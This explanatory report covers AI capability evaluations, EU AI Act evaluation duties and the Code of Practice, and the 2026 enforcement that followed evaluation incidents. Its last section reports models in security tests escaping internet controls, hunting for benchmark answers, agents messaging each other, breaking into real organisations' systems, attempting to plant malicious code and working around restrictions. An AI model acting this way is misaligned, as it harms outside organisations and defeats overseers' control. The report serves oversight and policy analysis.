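# Capability evaluation of AI models in law, and the public funding of evaluation science

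## What a capability evaluation is and what a law can use it for

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Developers, government bodies and outside testers run these tests on general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which companies build into many products. They pay most attention to frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, and to abilities that could cause great harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Laws and official codes in several countries now require or rely on such tests, and governments also fund research into better ones. How useful a test is to a law depends on what the test measures, and people use "what a model can do" to mean several things.

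### Capability, propensity and safeguards

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI and its risks, defines capabilities as the tasks or functions a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because performance on one occasion can be a poor guide to ability. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate this with an invented man, Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He may judge one vase correctly by guessing, or judge badly in a dim room despite having the skill. Even if he gets a whole collection right, he may have memorised those vases with their labels, or sorted them by wear when the forgeries happened to be the worn ones.

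Harding and Sharadin define a model as having a capability if, under some set of conditions, it would reliably succeed whenever it "tried". An output counts as an attempt at a task if it changes when the task changes and stays the same when only the wording changes. Calling it an attempt implies nothing about whether the model has a mind. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is right, but it is still 57 when the user changes 23 to 24, so the model was not adding. Harding and Sharadin cite a similar real case, in which researchers testing the causal reasoning of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, found that it had largely memorised one of the datasets.

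The phrase "some set of conditions" means that one setup in which a model reliably succeeds is enough to establish the capability. Failure in one setup establishes little, since a different prompt or an extra tool might have produced success. Elicitation is the effort to find the setup that brings out a model's full ability, and a tester who skips it will underestimate the model. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, lists common techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*: writing prompts that break a task into parts, giving the model access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of many answers, and having several copies of a model criticise one another's work. The possible gains, according to the paper, are comparable to those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, the amount of computation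 used to train a model.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes a system's capabilities, which are what it can do, from its propensities, which are what it tends to do. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks and can produce the best allocation, but tends not to because it has a gender or age bias.

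Capability and propensity also affect success differently as they increase. In a standard model of test-taking, the probability of success on a question is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In this model, more ability never lowers the probability of success. But a system with too little of a propensity such as risk aversion is reckless, and one with too much is unable to act. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore model propensity by multiplying a rising curve by a falling one, which makes success likely only within a range. In their experiments on six families of language models, capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. So a law may need only an upper limit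 on a dangerous capability, but both an upper and a lower limit on a propensity.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from using an ability on request, such as training it to refuse or filtering its inputs and outputs. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a virus may still be able to do so. The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025 through which providers can show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, treats capabilities, propensities and safeguards separately. Its safety chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists capabilities and propensities as separate sources of risk. Another provision covers whether safeguards withstand attack, and testers are to have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A propensity can also hide a capability, as when a model recognises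 a test and underperforms on it, and the code requires developers to minimise that risk too.

### Four kinds of test

A question benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. MMLU-Pro, for instance, is meant to test general understanding and reasoning. Such tests are easy to repeat and make models easy to compare. But *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) points out that one question may draw on factual recall, command of language and several sorts of reasoning at once. It can therefore be unclear which ability a higher score reflects.

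An agent task gives the model a goal and tools and lets it work through many steps. A common example from security training is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to get past the defences of a practice computer system and find a piece of hidden text. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that such tests can cover planning, tool use and repeated correction of the work, which a single question cannot.

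In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries. A tester might try different phrasings until a model that normally refuses gives instructions for making a toxin. Much red-teaming therefore tests safeguards more than ability. The results depend on who is on the team, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

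A human uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one conducted in a working laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these people, 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety filters off. Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

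Carro and colleagues exclude studies with human subjects from their definition of capability evaluation because these measure a model's effect rather than the model itself. Harding and Sharadin likewise separate "the model can do this" from "a person can do this using the model". Many legal rules are about what a person can do with a model. For example, the Code of Practice describes the risk from biological weapons partly in terms of lower barriers for malicious actors, and an uplift study comes closer to measuring that than any benchmark does.

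### From a score to a decision

To base a decision on a test score, a regulator must infer the model's ability from the score, infer the risk from that ability, and judge what to do about the risk.

A score reveals an ability only if the test measures what it is supposed to measure (construct validity), the model did not see the answers in training, and the elicitation was good enough. Jo and Wilson add a statistical condition. Most benchmarks average the answers, which assumes that an observed score is a true score plus random errors that cancel out over many questions. With AI models the errors often do not cancel, because a change of phrasing, sampling settings or surrounding text can shift performance systematically. Running the same questions in the same form a hundred times repeats the same bias. Scoring methods that account for which questions a model missed can also give two models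 with equal accuracy different levels of ability. A law that set a limit of, say, 80% correct would therefore also need to fix the phrasing, the settings and the scoring method.

Estimating risk from a model's ability requires facts about the world outside the test. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. For the harm to occur, someone must want to cause it, be able to draw the ability out of the model, get past the safeguards and do the parts of the job that the model cannot. Many decisions depend on marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to what people could already do without it.

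This gap can be wide in biology. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on problems they could solve at a computer, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. In the laboratory trial of Hong and colleagues, participants had to handle cells and equipment, and the advantage mostly disappeared. But that trial had only nine successes in all, so it could detect only a large effect. The researchers afterwards added an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with a model, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models tested are also now more than a year old. Zhang also found that models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so more practised users might get better results from the models than the people in such a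 study.

Deciding what to do requires a standard of acceptable risk, which no test supplies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no established mechanism for checking, before release, developers' decisions that a risk is acceptable. It also warns that failing to find risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when testers had little access or time. A weak test also weakens the decision based on it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that a system can win regulatory approval with a good score on a worn-out test while its real capabilities and risks are quite different from what the score suggests.

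### Evaluating a model and auditing a company

An evaluation examines a model, while an audit examines whether an organisation does what it claims or what a standard requires. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent experts with deep access to confidential information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. They argue against relying on model tests alone because risk also comes from computing hardware and company governance, and because a model can do harm inside the company without ever reaching the public. A biology test, for example, does not measure whether the developer protects the model from theft or whether its managers overrule its testers.

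An audit may include evaluations, but its strength depends on how much the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best of current practice and relies on what the company provides. At the highest level, which they say is not yet feasible, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

### Four legal uses, and why laws count computation

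A law can put a capability evaluation to four uses:

- a trigger: the result brings a model under a rule
- a duty: the developer must test, whatever the result turns out to be
- evidence: the results, and the records behind them, show compliance or breach
- a ground for action: the result justifies an authority in restricting a model, for example by delaying its release or ordering its withdrawal

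The Code of Practice has examples of most of these. Signatories must evaluate a model before they place it on the market, and their elicitation must be at least as good as the relevant wrongdoers could manage. They must also keep a detailed record of the evaluations for at least ten years. Scores can also exempt a developer from a requirement. The developer need not bring in outside evaluators if its model scores no higher on light benchmarks than one that has already been through the full process, and nothing else suggests a greater risk.

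For the trigger, however, lawmakers have mostly chosen a compute threshold rather than a test. This is an amount of training computation above which a duty or presumption applies; the EU AI Act's presumption starts at 10^25 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that training compute is a single number, is easy to calculate, and goes out of date more slowly than a benchmark. It adds that a developer who deliberately cuts compute while keeping the same methods gets a less capable model. Compute is linked to ability because a model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute grows, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains. If the trigger were a test instead, every developer would have to test well just to learn whether it had a duty to test.

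However, a threshold based on training computation errs in both directions. It misses capable models because better methods reach the same ability with less computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that developers can copy much of a large model's ability into a smaller one, and that further training for a special purpose typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. Ability also increasingly comes from how a model runs after training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, illustrates this with a capability that would need 10^26 operations of training if the model answered in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it could sample many answers or reason at length.

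The threshold also catches models that are no longer exceptional. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have duties under it, and warned of estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests also counting the computation used to run a model, though a regulator would find that harder to know in advance because it depends on the user. Ansari concludes that training compute remains useful for a first screening but is not enough on its own. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes much the same view.

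A hypothetical model, Heron, shows how the four uses fit together. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, requires their developers to test for dangerous abilities with good elicitation, and lets a regulator suspend a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Training Heron took 2 × 10^26 operations, so the law applies before anyone knows what Heron can do. The law doesn't cover a rival's small model that copies much of Heron's ability, because training it took too few operations.

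The developer now has a duty to test Heron properly, and whether it meets that duty does not depend on Heron's score. It has Heron try to break into 20 practice networks, and Heron succeeds in three. An outside evaluator repeats the exercise with better tools and more time, and Heron succeeds in 12. The regulator asks for the developer's records and finds that the developer gave Heron only one attempt at each network and no command line. This is evidence that the developer breached its duty, even if Heron turns out to be harmless.

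To suspend Heron, the regulator would also have to argue that the practice networks resemble real ones, that attackers could match the outside evaluator's tools, that Heron adds to what attackers can already do, and that the resulting risk is above what the law allows. The developer may reply that Heron refuses such requests from the public. The regulator can't answer that with the result of 12 out of 20, and needs a red team to find out how long the refusals last.

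## The European Union's duty to evaluate general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for large-scale risks. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) compared the EU with nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found such a binding duty only in the EU.

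The duty falls on a model's provider, the company that develops the model (or has it developed) and places it on the EU market under its own name. The company can be headquartered anywhere. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but for models already on the market by that date, they have until 2 August 2027. Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce the duty. It does so through its AI Office and has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

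The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models the Commission thinks the rules cover. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Code of Practice describes one way to meet the duty.

### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

The duty to evaluate applies only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", so a provider first has to know whether its model is general-purpose. Under the Act, such a model must display "significant generality" and be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The Commission decided that it could not feasibly list the tasks, so its guidelines use training compute instead. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text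 into images or video. A model trained only to transcribe speech, for example, is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, because it performs one narrow task. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and may take benchmarks into account in future.

*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition of the code by one of the people who led its drafting, quotes the Act's definition of systemic risk. Such a risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities" and has a significant effect on the EU market. The effect may come from the model's reach or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to spread at scale. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This test is relative, so an unchanged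 model can meet it one year and fall short the next because competitors have improved.

The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical methods such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 51 also presumes high-impact capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, so most providers can find out whether the rules apply by counting training operations, without evaluating the model's capabilities.

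The count includes the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, according to *Recital 111*, one of the statements of reasons that precede the Act's articles. The European Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary.

As more developers train models with over 10^25 floating-point operations, the fixed threshold covers more models that fall outside the relative definition because they are no longer among the most advanced. The code's drafting chairs therefore asked the Commission in July 2025 to consider new thresholds, including one based on capabilities, and to create a quick way to contest the presumption. They also asked it to state that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. A year later, the threshold was still 10^25.

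A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it (European Commission, *Article 52*). Notification may be due before training is complete, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). At that stage the provider has no finished model to evaluate, and it reports an estimate of its compute and how it made the estimate.

The provider can contest the classification in the same notification, but it bears the burden of proving that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. Under the Commission's FAQ, the provider can also argue that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. Here a capability evaluation affects whether the rules apply, since test results are an obvious way to support such an argument.

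Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and the model scores well below the leading models on every benchmark. The company notifies the Commission and attaches the scores to argue that the extra duties should not apply. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the company. If it rejects the argument, they apply from the moment the model passed the threshold. A company that delayed its evaluations while waiting for an answer could therefore have been in breach the whole time.

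The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Prighter's *Annex XIII* gives the criteria, which include the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), the size or quality of the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output. Recital 111 also mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Several of these require no capability test. A provider may ask for reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

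### What Article 55 requires

According to the European Commission, Article 55(1)(a) requires providers to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. They must also conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

Under the code, *model evaluation* covers a model's propensities, effects and affordances as well as its capabilities. Affordances are what the model's setup allows it to do, such as using tools or running many copies at once.

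The phrase *standardised protocols and tools* is harder to define. The code gives examples of methods, such as question sets, agent tasks, red-teaming, human uplift studies and simulations. It also mentions "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. But it names no particular test and no standard for running one. Its security provisions are much more specific. They call for 256-bit encryption of model parameters in transit and refer to a report on protecting them by RAND, a research organisation.

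Signatories may be able to rely on international standards where these cover the code's provisions. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the Act, cites delays in preparing standards for high-risk AI systems, which the Act regulates separately. Model evaluation has public benchmarks, such as MMLU-Pro, and written procedures, such as the British AI Security Institute's protocol for elicitation experiments, but the code gives no special status to either.

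*State of the art* is also hard to reconcile with "standardised". The code's glossary defines best practice as what providers of these models accept as the best available method at a given time, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". A standard normally records what practitioners already agree on, so a provider could follow one and still be behind the state of the art. The code deals with this by asking signatories to keep a justification for the methods they choose. The AI Office can examine that justification, but the provider still cannot be sure in advance whether a method is good enough.

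*Adversarial testing* applies to safeguards as well as abilities. The code requires developers to test how well a safeguard withstands attack if they rely on it to keep a risk acceptable. Such attacks include jailbreaking, in which someone words a request to get past a refusal, and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone trains the model further so that it no longer refuses.

### How a developer reaches a decision under the code

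Most of the relevant providers have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta has not, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A provider that does not sign must convince the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, though signing is not conclusive proof of compliance.

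A signatory first writes a framework explaining how it will assess risks and decide whether they are acceptable. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. During development it runs lighter evaluations at points it chose in advance, such as when training compute reaches a certain level. Before release it goes through the full process.

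The full process starts with identifying risks. The developer draws up a list from five broad types, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Four specific risks are always on the list:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

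For each risk, the developer writes scenarios. A cyberattack scenario might involve a small criminal group using the model to shut down a water company.

In risk modelling, the developer then breaks the scenario into the steps that would lead to harm. The group would have to find a weakness in the company's network, write a program to exploit it, move from the office computers to the pumps, and avoid detection. This analysis shows what to test and where the model would make the most difference. The developer also gathers information that does not depend on its own model, such as past incidents, expert interviews and what rival models can do.

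The developer must then evaluate the model, using both fixed tests and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. It uses the results to estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a probability distribution, a range of percentages paired with a range of losses in euros, or just a word such as "moderate" or "critical". Two developers with identical test results could therefore report risks in forms that can't be compared directly.

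To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the developer compares its findings with tiers it has defined itself. For the four specific risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached. In the cyber example, the tiers might be finding known flaws, breaking into a small and poorly defended network, and breaking into a well-defended one. The developer must also include a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation, and for improvements in the model after the test. If the model came close to the top tier, the developer might have to treat that tier as reached.

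The developer thus chooses what level of risk is acceptable. The code requires it to justify that choice but sets no limit. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must not proceed until it has taken measures to make the risk acceptable, such as adding safeguards or restricting access, and has assessed the model again.

Finally, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report, which must contain all evaluation results relevant to the risks, an account of the elicitation and scoring, comparisons with human performance where these exist, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples let the AI Office check whether a low score comes from inability, a refusal or a software fault. The developer must also explain in the report why it decided to go ahead and which foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning.

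The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office may let a developer acting in good faith send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The code does not require the AI Office's approval before release. It requires updates at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with some exceptions, and sooner if something materially undermines the original assessment. A better test method can trigger an earlier update, so a result that justified releasing a model may not justify keeping it on the market later.

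### Rigour, access and outside testers

The code requires "high scientific and technical rigour" and divides it into three properties. Internal validity means the result is accurate within the test setting. Developers can support it with large enough samples, repeated runs under varied conditions, and measures to keep test questions out of the training data. External validity means the result is a usable guide to behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means others can obtain the same result with the same data, code and conditions.

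Elicitation has to match both what wrongdoers could manage and how ordinary customers are likely to use the model. A model that customers will connect to a web browser and a code editor needs testing with similar tools. The developer may also have to give the model more computation per answer, or train it further, to bring out its abilities. The code is vague about how much effort is enough. It gives no figures for the resources of the wrongdoers whose elicitation testers must match, although for security against theft it describes outside attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million.

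Testing teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Under the code, this can be indicated by a relevant doctorate or equivalent research experience, the design of a published evaluation method that others have reviewed or widely used, or three years' work in the field. Teams need adequate access to the model, which can include its internal activity and written reasoning. They also need enough computation, engineering support and time. According to the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

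Besides running its own tests, the developer must bring in independent external evaluators. They may not be financially dependent on the developer or under its control. They must have expertise in the risk, adequate information security and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. The developer may not store or analyse their test inputs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass their tests.

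If the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified, it may go ahead without outside evaluators, but it must treat their absence as an additional source of uncertainty. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. This exception could apply often in fields with few qualified evaluators.

After release, the developer must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and its disclosure policy normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

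### The "similarly safe" exemption

The code exempts a model from external evaluation if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model, usually one of the developer's own. The model must score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks covering both general abilities and abilities relevant to the risk, though the developer may disregard increases too small to matter to the risk. There must also be no materially different risk scenario and no known change in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. A model that qualifies for every risk is also exempt from the six-monthly reports, provided the developer still updates the report when the reasoning in it no longer holds.

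This sensibly avoids repeated work when a developer releases a smaller or slightly revised version of a model it has already examined thoroughly. But a reference model need not have been through the full process. It can also be one that was on the market before the code was published in July 2025, if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A new frontier model would normally outscore such an old one, so this gap matters mainly for weaker models.

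The exemption also depends heavily on the benchmarks. If the reference model and the new one both score 97%, the test may be too easy to show whether the new model is far better at difficult tasks. To address this, the code requires the developer to use state-of-the-art benchmarks and add a safety margin for measurement error. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

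### The Commission's own powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand a provider's evaluation records and any other information it needs to assess compliance, rather than rely on what developers choose to report (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). Companies that build products on a model can prompt an inquiry by reporting alleged breaches through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

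The AI Office can also test a model itself, after consulting the board of member states' representatives. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can do so either to check compliance when the provider's documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The AI Office need not suspect a breach to investigate systemic risks.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access to a model's weights (its learned parameters), its source code, and the infrastructure that hosts it, along with every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can set a minimum connection speed so that a provider cannot obstruct an evaluation with a slow connection. It can also require the provider to switch off logging, to the extent necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and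 sound. Outside experts may carry out the evaluation. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership and staff, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months.

The implementing regulation is much less specific about the tests themselves, and prescribes neither the methods nor the result that would justify action. The closest thing to a standard is in Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets the European Commission request measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", but the article does not expressly require an evaluation for that step.

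In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, and can keep a model off the market. This requires both an apparent infringement of the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Evidence of a dangerous capability would not be enough if the provider seemed to have complied with the Act.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that refusing an information request is enough for a fine. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It generally has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. A new investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten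 years plus any time spent in court.

The Commission describes technical discussions with providers as its "first tool of choice", and intends to use its formal powers where discussions fall short. How much it can test also depends on its staffing. In 2025 the drafting chairs praised the AI Office's staff but considered them too few, and called for 100 people in its AI safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the Act.

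The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 appears not to have changed this core. The Commission's current online text marks the passages that the Omnibus amended, and none are in Articles 51, 52 or 92. The Omnibus's changes elsewhere include a ban on certain AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent.

### Cost and trade secrets

Developers' objections to the cost start from the amount of work, which requires several teams, weeks of testing for most risks, outside evaluators, and regularly updated reports. The code contains no estimate of the total, but it does limit the work. Scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, developers may reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate, and they may share test methods and infrastructure. Smaller companies can submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help.

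Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing arguments about whether the cost puts companies off the European market. One is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare fuller documents only for Europe, which is cheap compared with building the model. The other is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and making a different version for each market would be expensive, so signatories will follow the code worldwide. Both arguments suggest that a developer with global sales would not need to repeat most of the evaluation for each country. A small company that sells mainly in Europe has fewer sales over which to spread the cost.

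Evaluation could also expose trade secrets. The AI Office receives Model Reports unredacted, unless national security law requires redactions. These reports include plans for developing the model over the next six months. A competitor would gain a great deal from seeing a report, and even more from obtaining the model's weights, which the Commission can request.

Duties of confidentiality are the main protection for developers' sensitive information. Article 78 of the AI Act protects what developers submit, and they may remove sensitive details from the summaries they publish. Experts appointed by the Commission must maintain secure systems, and a provider can object to an expert who does not meet the criteria. When a provider under investigation asks to see the Commission's file, normally only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see unredacted documents from other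 companies.

These rules restrict what people may do with the information, but they cannot rule out a leak or theft. Switching off logs also removes one way for a provider to find out what happened to its model during an evaluation. But a provider that could see every query might learn the tests and train its next model to pass them. The implementing regulation lets the Commission decide how much logging must stop in each case.

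### What the rules assume about measurement

Taken together, the Act and the code depend on several assumptions about what people can measure:

- **Training compute indicates capability.** Recital 111 describes it as one of the relevant approximations when the Act came into force, and Article 51 builds a legal presumption on it.
- **Capabilities can be ranked.** A provider or regulator can tell whether a model matches the most advanced ones, even when models are good at different things.
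- **Tests predict risk.** According to Recital 111, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the systemic risk associated with it.
- **Tests before release reveal enough to decide on.** The same recital notes that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after release.
- **Testers can tell when elicitation is sufficient.** They must match wrongdoers whose skill and budget the code does not specify, and detect a model that underperforms on purpose.
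- **Risk tiers have measurable boundaries.** A developer can establish that a model is below a tier, with a margin wide enough to cover its own errors.
- **Similar scores mean similar risk.** The "similarly safe" exemption relies on light benchmarks, together with what the developer already knows, to show that a new model adds no material danger.

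## European enforcement after models escaped their tests

In the two weeks before the European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models in security tests had reached other organisations' computer systems. The Commission's first inquiries under the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models therefore concern evaluations, and whether the Act covers them.

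### The incidents

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models exploit software flaws. To estimate the models' full capabilities, it had turned off the filters that normally stop them from doing high-risk cyber work. The models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and a more capable research model that it never meant to release.

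A fuller account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes much of the behaviour to persistence on tasks that may have been impossible. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. Agents (copies of a model working on separate tasks) found ways to exchange messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. An OpenAI team had noticed such messages and forbidden internet access in late May. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was.

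OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed, across three separate incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that builds and helps run such tests, had left the connection open. Claude mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. One older model continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped.

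Anthropic later found a fourth case in a wider search. All four occurred in evaluations built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said its models had reached the internet through a misconfiguration in one of Irregular's tests.

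The British government's evaluator, AISI, had a similar problem when it ran one cyber evaluation 122 times across seven models between 25 and 28 July. In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real targets outside the test. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it.

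AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and disabled some safeguards to imitate a real attacker, so the agents had not escaped. It then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October it was able to resume most testing, with live monitoring and tighter control of internet access, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes.

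On 9 October Anthropic published another report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### From briefings to planned proceedings

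OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission before disclosing the incidents publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Officials had not yet decided whether to follow up formally. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). It did not name them. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president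 for technology, later said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews story.

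In November the Commission pressed both companies further on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek.

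On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings can end in a fine, but opening them would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

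### The scientific panel

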